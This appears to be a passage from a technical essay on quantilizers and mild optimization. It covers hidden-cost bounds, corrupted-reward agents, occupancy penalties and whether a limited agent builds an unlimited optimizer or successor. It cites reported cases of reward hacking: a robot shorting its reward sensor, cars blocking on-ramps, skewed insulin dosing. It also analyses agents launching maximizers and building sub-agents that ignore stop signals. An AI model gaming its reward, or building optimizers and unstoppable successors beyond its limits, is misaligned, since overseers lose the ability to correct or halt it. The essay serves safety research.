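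This works only if chance events don't change p. Suppose one choice raises p from 1% to nearly 100%, an unlikely market shock cuts it back to 1%, and a second choice raises it to nearly 100% again. Each choice was nearly 100 times as likely as under γ, so the combined ratio is almost 10,000. An agent in an unpredictable world has to track the combined ratio so far and stop being selective when it reaches the limit.

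A base distribution loses much less when its choices are correlated across rounds. Suppose a firm employs a thousand traders, and its base distribution picks one of them at random. The firm knows the traders' skills, which vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 per round. The ten best traders are then the top 1% of policies, and drawing one of them gains about 333 over 250 rounds, because differences in skill add up across rounds instead of cancelling out. The ratio is still at most 100, but the agent can only do what some trader at the firm would do.

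One draw also has to cover everything the agent will ever do. If the firm draws a new policy every January, the ratio may reach 100 in the first year and 10,000 over the first two years.

### Hidden costs that attach to states

An agent can keep more of the step-by-step gain if its designers assume something about where the harm lies. Vanessa Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) uses finite Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential decisions. Such a process has finitely many states and actions, and the current state and chosen action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state s has a reward U(s), which is multiplied by a discount factor β between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

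The hidden cost takes the same form. Every state s has an unknown penalty c(s) ≥ 0, which the agent incurs whenever it is there. A policy's total cost then depends only on its occupancy, the share of discounted time that it spends in each state:

d_π(s) = (1 − β)·Σ βᵗ·P(the agent is in s at time t).

Suppose the base policy γ has an expected hidden cost of at most η. In the worst case, as with single actions, all of the cost falls on the state whose occupancy the agent has raised by the largest factor. The best guarantee therefore comes from choosing π to maximize

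Σ d_π(s)·U(s) − η·max_s [d_π(s)/d_γ(s)].

Kosoy calls a policy that achieves this maximum quantilal. If the agent could divide its time among states in any way, a quantilal policy would be an ordinary quantilizer over states. But the agent has to move from one state to another, so some divisions of its time are impossible.

As an illustration, suppose a trading desk is always in one of three states. An ordinary portfolio earns $1,000 a day, a leveraged one, bought partly with borrowed money, $2,000, and an exposed one, which could bring down the lenders, $10,000. From the ordinary portfolio, the desk can stay put or take on leverage. From the leveraged one, it can return to ordinary or become exposed. After one exposed day it always returns to ordinary. Human traders take each of the two risky steps with a probability of 10%, and their hidden cost averages at most $100 a day. With β close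 to 1, the long-run figures are:

| Policy | Ordinary | Leveraged | Exposed | Daily profit | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human traders | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | $1,171 | 1 | $1,071 |
| Quantilal policy | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.8% | $1,905 | 5.3 | $1,376 |
| Step by step, q = 0.1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | $4,333 | 37 | $633 |

The step-by-step quantilizer takes both risky steps every time, because each has the highest score and uses exactly its full allowance. The quantilal policy always takes on leverage but then chooses the exposed portfolio only 10% of the time, as humans do. Up to a ratio of 5.3, each unit increase in the ratio adds $171 of profit at a possible cost of $100. Above 5.3, the agent can raise its profit only by choosing the exposed portfolio more often, which adds $77 for the same possible cost.

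The example also shows why the policy has to be random. An agent that never took the second step would have a guarantee of $945, and one that always took it would have a guarantee of $633. Both are worse than imitation. A quantilal policy generally needs to randomize, unlike an ordinary optimal policy for a Markov decision process, which never needs to. With this kind of discounting, though, a quantilal policy can be stationary, meaning that its probabilities depend only on the current state.

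Kosoy also proves that a computer can find an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The method is a linear program, a type of problem with efficient standard solutions. Its unknowns are the guaranteed value V and the share of discounted time φ(s, a) that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The program makes V as large as possible under these constraints:

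- The shares are non-negative and add up to 1.
- The time spent in each state matches the flow into it from the starting distribution and from other states.
- The agent spends no time in states that the base policy never visits.
- For every state s that the base policy does visit, V is at most the expected reward minus η·d_π(s)/d_γ(s).

The last constraint covers every place where the adversary might put the whole cost. Dividing φ(s, a) by the total time in s gives the probability of action a in that state. Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization, at least when someone can write down all the states. The program also needs the exact transition probabilities and the base policy's occupancy, both of which an agent lacks if it has to learn how its environment works or sees only part of its current state.

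The most consequential assumption is that the penalties add up over states. The quantilal policy in the example takes on leverage at every opportunity, which makes a course with twenty such steps 10²⁰ times as likely as under γ, but its occupancy ratio stays at 5.3 however long it runs. That is acceptable if all harm comes from being in the exposed state. In Taylor's share-trading example, a state that records only the number of shares held cannot represent the penalty for a hostile program, because the same holding can go with countless different files. If the state includes the contents of the file, the occupancy limit does protect against the program, but no computer could solve the linear program, which would have more than 2^1,000,000 states. The designers therefore have to decide in advance which features of the past might matter.

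### States whose reward is wrong

A state can also mislead an agent by giving a false reading of its reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. They call a state corrupt if the observed reward there differs from the true one. Let n be the number of states and m the largest number that may be corrupt, with all rewards between 0 and 1. Their agent then does the following:

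1. It moves at random until it has visited every state.
2. It lists the states with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ.
3. It picks one of these with equal probability, goes there and stays.

The base distribution here gives every state the same probability, and no human behaviour enters into it. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, the true reward that an agent loses compared with one that knows the true rewards. With δ = 1 − √(m/n), they prove that the long-run regret per step is at most

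1 − (1 − √(m/n))².

The formula follows from the cost bound. A state picked at random is corrupt with probability at most m/n. One assumption implies that the agent can keep at least a share 1 − δ of all states, so the chance that it settles in a corrupt one is at most (m/n)/(1 − δ). Its expected true reward is then at least δ·[1 − (m/n)/(1 − δ)]. A higher threshold raises the first factor and lowers the second, and at the best threshold both equal 1 − √(m/n). The regret is therefore at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, and at most 0.36 if 4% are. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to maximize its observed reward, can have a regret close to 1.

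The guarantee depends on favorable assumptions. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so no mistake is irreversible. It must also be able to stay in any state, which Everitt and colleagues say is typically untrue outside toy problems. High rewards must be common: for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states may have a true reward below δ, so, for example, at least half must have a true reward of 0.5 or more. The initial random walk through every state would be disastrous in any environment with a truly dangerous state.

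Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 but is truly worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles are worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles are worth 0.1. They compared the agent over 100 runs of a million steps with Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much reward each action leads to. The table gives the average true reward. Its last column is calculated for an agent equally likely to settle on each goal tile and on the corrupt tile.

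| Goal tiles | Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizer did about as well as expected from an even draw. With one goal tile, it did much worse at the two higher thresholds. The selection rule doesn't explain this, since all three thresholds allow the same two tiles. Results also vary widely between runs, because in each run the agent ends up on either a goal tile or the corrupt one. The regret bound doesn't apply to this grid, where most tiles are worth only 0.1.

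When the agent cannot stay in one state, the obvious extension is to sample from high-scoring policies. Everitt and colleagues warn that this will typically give poor guarantees. If there are many ways to reach and leave a single corrupt state, many policies can get their high scores there, and a random draw only decides which route the agent takes. The cost bound still holds but is of little use. If policies that exploit the corrupt state make up 5% of the base distribution, the bound on the probability of choosing one is 100% at q = 0.05. A base distribution modeled on human behavior might give those policies a far lower probability than a uniform one.

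Everitt and colleagues offer their own general version for theoretical purposes only. It requires the policies it samples from to get their rewards in separate sets of states, and it favours policies that get rewards in many states, because a few corrupt states affect those policies less. Its guarantee is weak when the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewarding states.

### Penalizing changes in occupancy

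A penalty on departures from the base policy is easier to use in large environments than a random draw over states. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compare applying this penalty to the agent's action probabilities with applying it to its occupancy. They assume that U has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good stand-in for short commutes as long as people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

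Where Kosoy's formula uses the largest occupancy ratio, Laidlaw and colleagues use an average called the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. It is the mean of d_π/d_γ − 1 over the states and actions that the new policy visits. If the new policy never does anything that the base policy would never do, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in U − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r,

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. For example, with r = 0.6, χ² = 4 and a gain of 1.8 in U, the true reward rises by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If the same gain in U requires a χ² of 9, the right-hand side is negative, and the true reward may fall.

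Like the KL penalty, a χ² penalty restricts only an average. A ratio of at most 100 everywhere implies a χ² of at most 99, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose the base policy spends one millionth of its time in a disastrous state. A cap of 100 on the ratio limits the agent to 0.01% of its time there, while a χ² of 99 allows up to 1%. The χ² penalty is better suited to rewards that are moderately wrong in many places than to rare catastrophes.

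By contrast, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Their simulation of an AI that doses a diabetes patient's insulin shows why. In the simulation, U gives the price of the insulin more weight than the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time is almost the same as the base policy at every dose, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy applies directly to the unusual blood sugar levels.

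The experiments trained policies with each kind of penalty at a range of strengths, using five random seeds per setting. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) at the best strength, for the four environments where the two kinds of penalty differ. In the pandemic simulator, the AI sets lockdown rules and U omits the political damage they cause. In the tomato grid, a robot also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered.

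| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on U, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

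Training on U without a penalty did great damage in all four tasks. Penalties on actions prevented this but gave essentially no improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The occupancy penalty did better than the action penalties in all four tasks. It achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the insulin task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These results are optimistic, because choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a designer with a flawed U does not have.

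The occupancy ratio is also hard to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second neural network, which learns to tell the agent's states and actions from those of the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that agents trained this way still enter states and take actions that never occur under the base policy, where the guarantee does not apply. The second network had received too little training to recognize these cases, and training it more made them much rarer. Liu and colleagues detected none in the pandemic and insulin tasks, but they caution that the network may be unable to detect rare events. This is a serious weakness in a safety measure, because an adversary would attach the hidden harm to rare events.

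Liu and colleagues also propose a different objective. They train the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with U, and show that its gain is at least

r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²),

where g is the gain in U. In the example with r = 0.6, χ² = 4 and g = 1.8, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.33 to 0.38. Their agents had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, while their expected true reward was merely competitive. The designer still has to supply r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

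A more basic difficulty is that a real improvement may look as unusual as an exploit. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in four small grid environments, with ten random seeds each, by comparing three trained policies: a safe starting policy, one trained on the true reward, and one that exploits errors in the observed reward. In many cases, no strength of occupancy penalty ranked the policy trained on the true reward first.

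For example, suppose the safe policy has an observed reward of 10, the intended policy 20 and the exploit 40, and that the intended policy and the exploit diverge from the safe policy by 2 and 5. The intended policy scores higher than the safe one only if the penalty per unit of divergence is below 5, and higher than the exploit only if the penalty is above 6.7, so no penalty makes it score highest. If the exploit had a divergence of 10, any penalty between 2.5 and 5 would work. Limiting the whole policy therefore helps only if harmful behaviour diverges further from the base distribution than useful behaviour does, and by enough to offset its higher reward.

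## Whether the bound covers an optimizer that the agent builds

A quantilizer's limit applies only to its own actions, but one of those actions may be to write, launch or hire an optimizer that has no such limit. For example, a trading assistant could start a program that trades on its own for years. The cost bound covers the program's harm as long as the cost function c counts it, but the designers may badly underestimate that harm.

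### Why the harm is already in the bound

Let P(disaster | a) be the chance that action a leads to disaster by any route, including through a program that it sets running. Taking this chance as the hidden cost c(a) in the cost bound gives

P_Q(disaster) ≤ P_γ(disaster)/q.

The program that the agent builds may make a million decisions, each far more selective than the quantilizer's own. Unlike the agent's repeated decisions, these don't multiply the ratio, because they are part of the world's response to the action a, and the bound assumes that this response is the same no matter who takes the action.

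Satisficers have no such protection. MIRI notes the obvious objection that a satisficer might build an expected utility maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to clear a threshold. The reference entry *Mild optimization* adds that a satisficer may build a maximizer as readily as another satisficer. A quantilizer can delegate to a maximizer only with limited probability. If γ gives that action a probability of one in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it with probability at most one in ten million in each decision, even if nothing else would raise U as much.

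### When q is as small as the chance of building

Let B be the set of actions that build a strong optimizer, and γ(B) their total probability under the base distribution. Adding up the limit on each action gives

Q(B) ≤ γ(B)/q.

Suppose that γ(B) = 0.001. At q = 0.1, the probability that the agent builds a strong optimizer is at most 1%. At q = 0.001, the bound rises to 100%, and the agent is certain to build one if the actions in B score best.

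Actions that build an optimizer may well score best, so the worst case is less far-fetched here than for most tasks. A strong optimizer aimed at U will usually raise U further than any single trade can, but if U leaves out something important, that same strength causes the damage. Most human attempts to build one fail or have some other aim, and those will rank lower. The competent attempts aimed at U will rank at the top, and they are the most dangerous.

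How much this matters depends on how often builds lead to disaster. If every action in B did, the human chance of disaster would be at least 0.001 per choice, so an estimate of one in a million would be too low. That estimate can be right only if, on average, at most one build in a thousand is disastrous. The table gives the largest probabilities the bound allows in each case, if all disasters come from B.

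| q | Building an optimizer | Disaster, if 1 build in 1,000 is disastrous | Disaster, if every build is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The cost bound holds in every row. If only one build in a thousand is disastrous, the agent can build an optimizer at every opportunity and still be fairly safe, unless q is so small that the agent can pick out the disastrous builds.

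The designers need to know how often building an optimizer leads to disaster, but they have few examples to learn from. A firm that has observed 20,000 human choices will have seen about 20 in which someone built an optimizer. Even if one in ten of these choices led to disaster, there would be a 12% chance that all 20 went well. At that rate, the base distribution's chance of disaster would be one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, and a 0.001-quantilizer's chance could be as high as 10%.

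*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer's setting to a knob that seems to improve performance but raises the risk as designers turn it, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. Suppose that launching a strong optimizer has a forecast profit of $10 million. Launches alone then add $100,000 to the agent's average forecast at q = 0.1, $1 million at q = 0.01 and $10 million at q = 0.001, so each reduction in q looks like an improvement. Trials at a mild setting give little warning. At q = 0.1, the agent has an 82% chance of making twenty trial decisions without launching an optimizer, whereas at q = 0.001 it launches one in its first decision.

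Building one strong optimizer can also be enough, because the program keeps running. Over 250 independent choices, a human with γ(B) = 0.001 has a 22% chance of building at least one, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may have a 92% chance.

### Who finishes what the action starts

The bound requires P(disaster | a) to be the same whether a human or the quantilizer takes action a. This assumption is reasonable for a finished program that runs by itself, but false for an action such as "start an AI project", because the result depends on hundreds of later choices by whoever started it.

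Suppose that one human choice in 1,000 starts a project to automate the firm's trading. The project ends in disaster only if whoever runs it skips the outside test, connects the system to live accounts and removes its spending limit. Human managers do each of these things independently with a probability of 10%, so one project in 1,000 ends in disaster, and the chance that a human choice leads to disaster this way is one in a million. The designers conclude that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a chance of at most one in 100,000 per choice of causing a disaster this way.

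But the agent may also run the project, quantilizing each later choice. All three careless choices save time and raise the profit forecast, so quantilizing may increase the probability of each by the full factor that the bound allows. The last column of the table gives the largest chance of disaster when a 0.1-quantilizer decides whether to start the project.

| Who carries on | Projects that end in disaster | Chance of disaster per choice |
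|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.8% | 1 in 12,500 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |
| Maximizer of U | 100% | 1 in 100 |

If the same 0.1-quantilizer is in charge throughout, the chance of disaster is 1,000 times what the designers expected, because they assigned the wrong cost to starting a project. If c includes what the quantilizer will do afterwards, the base distribution's chance of disaster is one in 1,000, and ten times that is 1%, as in the table. But the one-in-1,000 figure describes a human who starts a project and then hands it to the quantilizer. Records of human conduct contain no such cases, and to collect some, the designers would have to hand projects to the quantilizer and risk the disasters they want to count.

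Quantilizing over whole policies removes part of this error. An agent that draws a complete human plan makes all three careless choices only if the plan includes them, so its chance of disaster is again at most one in 100,000. But the plan does not specify the choices of a system that the project creates. Those choices remain part of the world's response, and the bound covers them only if human projects in the base distribution would produce the same system.

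Whether the bound covers an optimizer that the agent builds depends on how the designers describe actions. If an action is the exact text of a program, a human and a quantilizer who submit the same text start the same program. If the action is "write a program that trades well", a more skilled agent will write a stronger program under the same description. Estimates of harm based on human records then come from weaker programs than the ones the agent writes.

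In *Against mimicry*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives an example of how imitating humans can go wrong when the imitator's abilities differ from theirs. A human stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and lets the pile collapse the other 5%. A robot can also stack the blocks, but needs 10 seconds, and it can fail in almost exactly the way the human does. The human never stacks blocks slowly, so by several natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time, 20 times as often as the human does.

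Giving the work back to a human doesn't fully restore the human record either. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design an agent that normally maximizes its expected reward but yields control to a trusted mentor, a person or another AI, when it has too little confidence in the outcome. Their safety guarantee requires that the mentors never cause the bad event. They say that researchers must study how feasible this is when a mentor inherits others' past actions. A manager who takes over an agent's half-finished AI project may never have seen code like it, and may be more careless or confused than the 10% figures suggest. Ebtekar and Cohen add that if the agent has already created a successor without the same safeguard, the mentor may be powerless to stop it.

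### What counts as building an optimizer

The set B has no clear boundary. *Mild optimization* uses a thermostat, which holds one part of the world at a chosen temperature, to show how an agent can add optimization to its surroundings without building anything like a full agent. A thermostat does little harm because it can only turn the heating on or off, but other simple devices have many more possible actions.

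Suppose an analyst writes a short script that draws 10,000 trades from γ and keeps the one with the highest profit forecast. The script is at most 10,000 times as likely as γ to return any particular trade. If a disastrous trade has a one-in-a-million probability under γ and the highest forecast of all, the script returns it in about 1% of runs. Suppose also that 5% of analysts' choices are to run such a script and make the trade it returns. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 may then run the script every time, and its chance of disaster is about 1%. Designers who measured the human risk only on trades that people picked by hand would have expected a chance of at most one in 50,000.

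The script takes only a few lines, so the effort of building something is a poor guide to how strongly it optimizes. *Mild optimization* raises a similar concern about far more capable systems. A sufficiently intelligent person might get lazy and build an AI to do the work, and an agent should not count as a mild optimizer just because building a strong one took little effort.

A hired firm is also an optimizer, often with hundreds of staff and a goal that its contract states incompletely. This case is less troubling because people have hired firms for centuries, and the human record includes much of the harm that firms do. A firm's staff may also notice that the client can't have meant the contract literally. That protection weakens if the firm passes the work to an AI system.

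The cost bound doesn't depend on exactly which actions the designers include in B. They use B only to identify actions whose cost they have probably underestimated, so they can leave out building a thermostat with a well-known record, even if it is technically an optimizer.

How an agent sets up an optimizer can matter as much as whether it builds one. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) models sub-agents as new physical processes that an agent can create. In its example, an agent that runs a car factory can build a second assembly line controlled by a sub-agent. One version of the sub-agent stops production when the main agent sends a signal, while the other cannot process the signal and keeps building cars. Both versions cost the same to build. One agent design in the paper is indifferent to building the unstoppable version, while a modified design avoids it.

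If a quantilizer scored the two versions equally and kept both in full, it would choose each as often as people do. Suppose it is choosing how to build the line, and 1% of human builders leave out the stop signal. If U counts cars, the unstoppable line scores slightly higher because it may keep producing after a signal. With q = 0.1, the agent then leaves out the stop signal 10% of the time. An advantage of one car is enough, since the top-q rule depends only on the order of the scores.

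An optimizer could also arise inside the agent's calculations, for instance in the search that estimates U. *Mild optimization* says that such internal optimizers should also count against an agent's mildness. The cost bound doesn't cover them if they act through anything other than the action the agent draws, because γ assigns no probability to other routes.

### People now launch AI agents routinely

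MIRI expected a quantilizer not to delegate to a maximizer because doing so might be "bizarre" under the base distribution. Few people had an AI agent to delegate to in 2015. Today, a base distribution drawn from programmers' behavior would include many launches of agents, although most of these agents carry out a set task and then stop, and it is debatable how many belong in B.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing coding and other work to AI agents, grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. More than 10% of users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found signs of coding agents in 72% of 12,794 recently created projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared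 with 26% of 127,670 older ones. Many of the new projects are for building AI agents or tools for them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) lists the ability to call sub-agents among the features that distinguish coding agents from earlier coding tools. One human action may therefore start several agents.

These figures count people and projects, so they don't directly give the probability that a person's next action launches an agent. That probability also depends heavily on whose conduct the designers use. Among people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the past 28 days, Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with accounts through an organization and almost all of OpenAI's own staff. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), shows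 a similar divide. At organizations with annual revenues above $1 billion, 40% of respondents say they are scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organizations has stayed at 22%.

As launching agents becomes common, even a mild quantilizer can make it a standard response. Suppose that 10% of a programmer's actions launch an agent and that one launch in ten million ends in disaster. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 may launch an agent every time. Its chance of disaster per action would then be one in ten million, which is ten times the programmer's own risk from launches but still very low.

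Now suppose that the company behind the agent replaces its model with a more capable one, and one launch in 10,000 ends in disaster. The programmer types the same command as before, but the human risk rises to one in 100,000 per action and the quantilizer's to one in 10,000. The quantilizer's risk is still ten times the human's, but designers who rely on last year's records will put both risks a thousand times too low. Even if they describe human behavior accurately, their estimate of its expected harm will be out of date.

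Cohen and Hutter give the best argument that human conduct makes a low-risk base distribution, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should not make such a large error. This argument is convincing about the imitator's own actions. But a person who launches an AI agent may cause something that no person has ever done, and so may a perfect imitation of that person. The imitation launches agents only as often as people do, whereas a quantilizer may launch them up to 1/q times as often.

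### Removing such actions from the base

The designers can respond by removing B from the base distribution. They set the probability of every action in B to zero and divide the other probabilities by 1 − γ(B) so that they add up to 1 again. A quantilizer never takes an action with zero probability, so whatever the value of q, it does not build a strong optimizer through any single action that the designers have recognized as doing so.

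The exclusion costs little in safety. Call the new distribution γ′. Because hidden costs are never negative, removing actions can't increase the sum of the remaining costs, and

E_γ′[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/(1 − γ(B)).

If γ(B) = 0.001, removing B raises the base distribution's expected cost by at most about 0.1%. Removing half of the distribution's probability would at most double its expected cost. The designers can therefore exclude every doubtful action if they can accept the loss of performance. That loss could be large at a firm where people do most of their work through AI agents, because the remaining actions might mostly be answering e-mail.

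A filter that misses some members of B is still useful. If it removes 99% of B's probability in the illustration, a probability of about one in 100,000 remains. The upper limit on the probability that the agent builds an optimizer then falls from 1% to 0.01% at q = 0.1, and from 100% to 1% at q = 0.001. But the top-q rule favours the highest-scoring actions that the filter missed, and at q = 0.00001 the agent may again build an optimizer every time.

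Existing methods for detecting AI agents miss many of them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a detector for unsanctioned agents on company computers, but it excludes agents that run in the cloud because they leave no trace on the laptop. Robbes and colleagues found files or file settings typical of coding agents in 7,680 of the new GitHub projects. They found another 1,510 projects with agents but no such files by searching the records of code changes, so a search for files alone would have missed about one in six of the projects they detected. They also see strong signs that agents do more of the work than their methods detect.

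Those cases are easier because the detectors look for known products that have already left traces. A filter on the base distribution has to classify an action before it has any effects, and the program involved may be one that nobody has seen before.

An agent can also build an optimizer through actions that each look ordinary. It might rent a server, download a model and write the code that connects them, all on different days. Or it might send a colleague an e-mail recommending an AI contractor. To catch these cases, the filter must predict what each action will lead to, given everything the agent has done before. Designers who could predict this reliably could account for much of the harm in U, and would need a quantilizer less.

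Ebtekar and Cohen's design avoids the need for an explicit list. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that they could fall to some large negative value −L. After long experience of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that its optimizing part will never be the first to cause an event E if

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize E, and C is a constant. Nobody has to write that program, as long as it exists and L is large enough. Each additional bit doubles the required L, though, and nobody knows how many bits it takes to recognize a strong optimizer. The idealized agent is also impossible to compute, and it avoids beneficial novelties along with harmful ones.

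This guarantee also weakens if mentors routinely launch agents. Once a mentor has caused E, the optimizing part may cause it for the nth time only if n·log²(n + 1) is greater than L·2^(−K − C). This condition isn't met while E is rare, but n rises each time a mentor causes E. If E is the launch of any AI agent and the mentors launch agents every day, the optimizing part will eventually be free to launch them too.

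If the work requires other AI agents, designers could use a narrower filter that lets the quantilizer launch only agents that are themselves limited. *Mild optimization* acknowledges that building a second mild AI could count as a mild solution. The filter would then have to recognize whether a program is an optimizer and also verify that it is limited.

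## Whether successors keep the same limit

A filter that lets a quantilizer launch only limited agents has to check every launch. The check would matter less if the quantilizer built only agents with the same limit. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it builds only successors that think the same way in that respect and changes its own code only in ways that preserve that way of thinking. Even a dangerous agent can be stable in this sense. An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in that goal, because agents with other goals would make fewer paperclips. A quantilizer's successors should also draw at random from the top fraction q.

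Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, apply the term to safety mechanisms that an AI would not disable if it could. They note that language models of the time did not obviously have problems of this kind, so researchers disagreed about whether the problems would need solving. They expect more risk from models that have unstable preferences and step back from a task to reconsider their priorities.

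### Why a satisficer may build a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers a satisficer that is content once its expected utility reaches a threshold. If it values each paperclip equally and has a target of 9, it is content once it is 90% sure it has made ten. If meeting the target takes a complicated plan and the satisficer can rewrite its own code, turning itself into a maximizer may be the easiest solution, because a maximizer never makes a decision with lower expected utility than the one the satisficer would have made in its place. The exception is when others punish maximizers.

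Rewriting itself as a maximizer is usually only one of a satisficer's acceptable options, but a reader called BruceyB found a case in which it is the only one. A game show begins with a coin toss. The loser gets 8 paperclips. The winner is offered 9 and gets 10 by turning them down. A satisficer with a target of 9 would accept the 9, so before the toss its expected total is 8.5, which is below its target. A maximizer would hold out for the 10, so its expected total is 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. If it could choose a complete strategy before the toss, it would not need to rewrite itself, but it would play exactly as a maximizer does.

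Another reader objected that an agent whose utility stops rising at 9 has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. This bound doesn't make an agent mild. In an example from *Mild optimization*, an AI gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, but it may still use vast resources to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

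Yudkowsky calls the satisficer reflectively consistent, because it approves of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable.

### Why a quantilizer is less willing

According to *Mild optimization*, a quantilizer "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer". In that entry's version of the design, the base distribution is over the outcomes expected if the agent takes a null action, which is roughly doing nothing. The adversary who places the hidden costs can make an outcome very bad if it was very improbable under that distribution. A maximizer steers the world toward one particular outcome, so building one narrows the future as much as steering there directly would. The limit of 1/q therefore applies to an unlikely outcome however the agent brings it about.

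A quantilizer over human actions has less protection because its base distribution includes the maximizers that people build and everything those maximizers do. If q is no larger than the probability that people build one, the quantilizer may build one every time. Using the null action as the base avoids this, but *Mild optimization* points out that the agent will also fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable under the status quo.

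The proxy utility U doesn't discourage the agent from creating a less limited successor. The trading assistant's forecast profits are $20,000 at q = 0.1, $50,000 at q = 0.01 and $80,000 at q = 0.001. If it may hand its job to a successor with any of these settings, the successor with q = 0.001 scores highest on U, although its guaranteed net value is −$20,000. A pure maximizer would score higher still. Only the low probability of such successors under γ makes the assistant unlikely to choose one.

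### Giving the agent a reason to keep its random draw

This is a standard objection to every design that acts at random. Under an ordinary utility function, a random mix of actions is optimal only if each action in the mix is optimal on its own. An agent that sometimes takes its second-best action can therefore raise its expected utility by removing the randomness from its own code, and a more capable agent has more opportunities to do so.

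A researcher who writes as Diffractor offers a way out in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*. The agent has a whole set of possible utility functions instead of one. It scores each distribution over actions by its average utility under whichever function in the set gives the lowest average. Diffractor calls this kind of worst-case goal an infrafunction. To get a quantilizer, the set must contain every function V that satisfies

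Σ γ(a)·|U(a) − V(a)| ≤ ε.

In other words, the agent believes that U differs from true utility by at most ε on average over the base distribution, and it has no other information about the error. The difference is an absolute value, so unrecorded benefits use up the allowance ε as well as unrecorded harms. The worst function in the set concentrates the error just as Taylor's adversary concentrates the hidden cost, which gives the score

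E_Q[U] − ε·max_a [Q(a)/γ(a)].

For a quantilizer, this equals E_Q[U] − ε/q, which is Taylor's guarantee. A quantilizer with a suitable q achieves the highest possible score.

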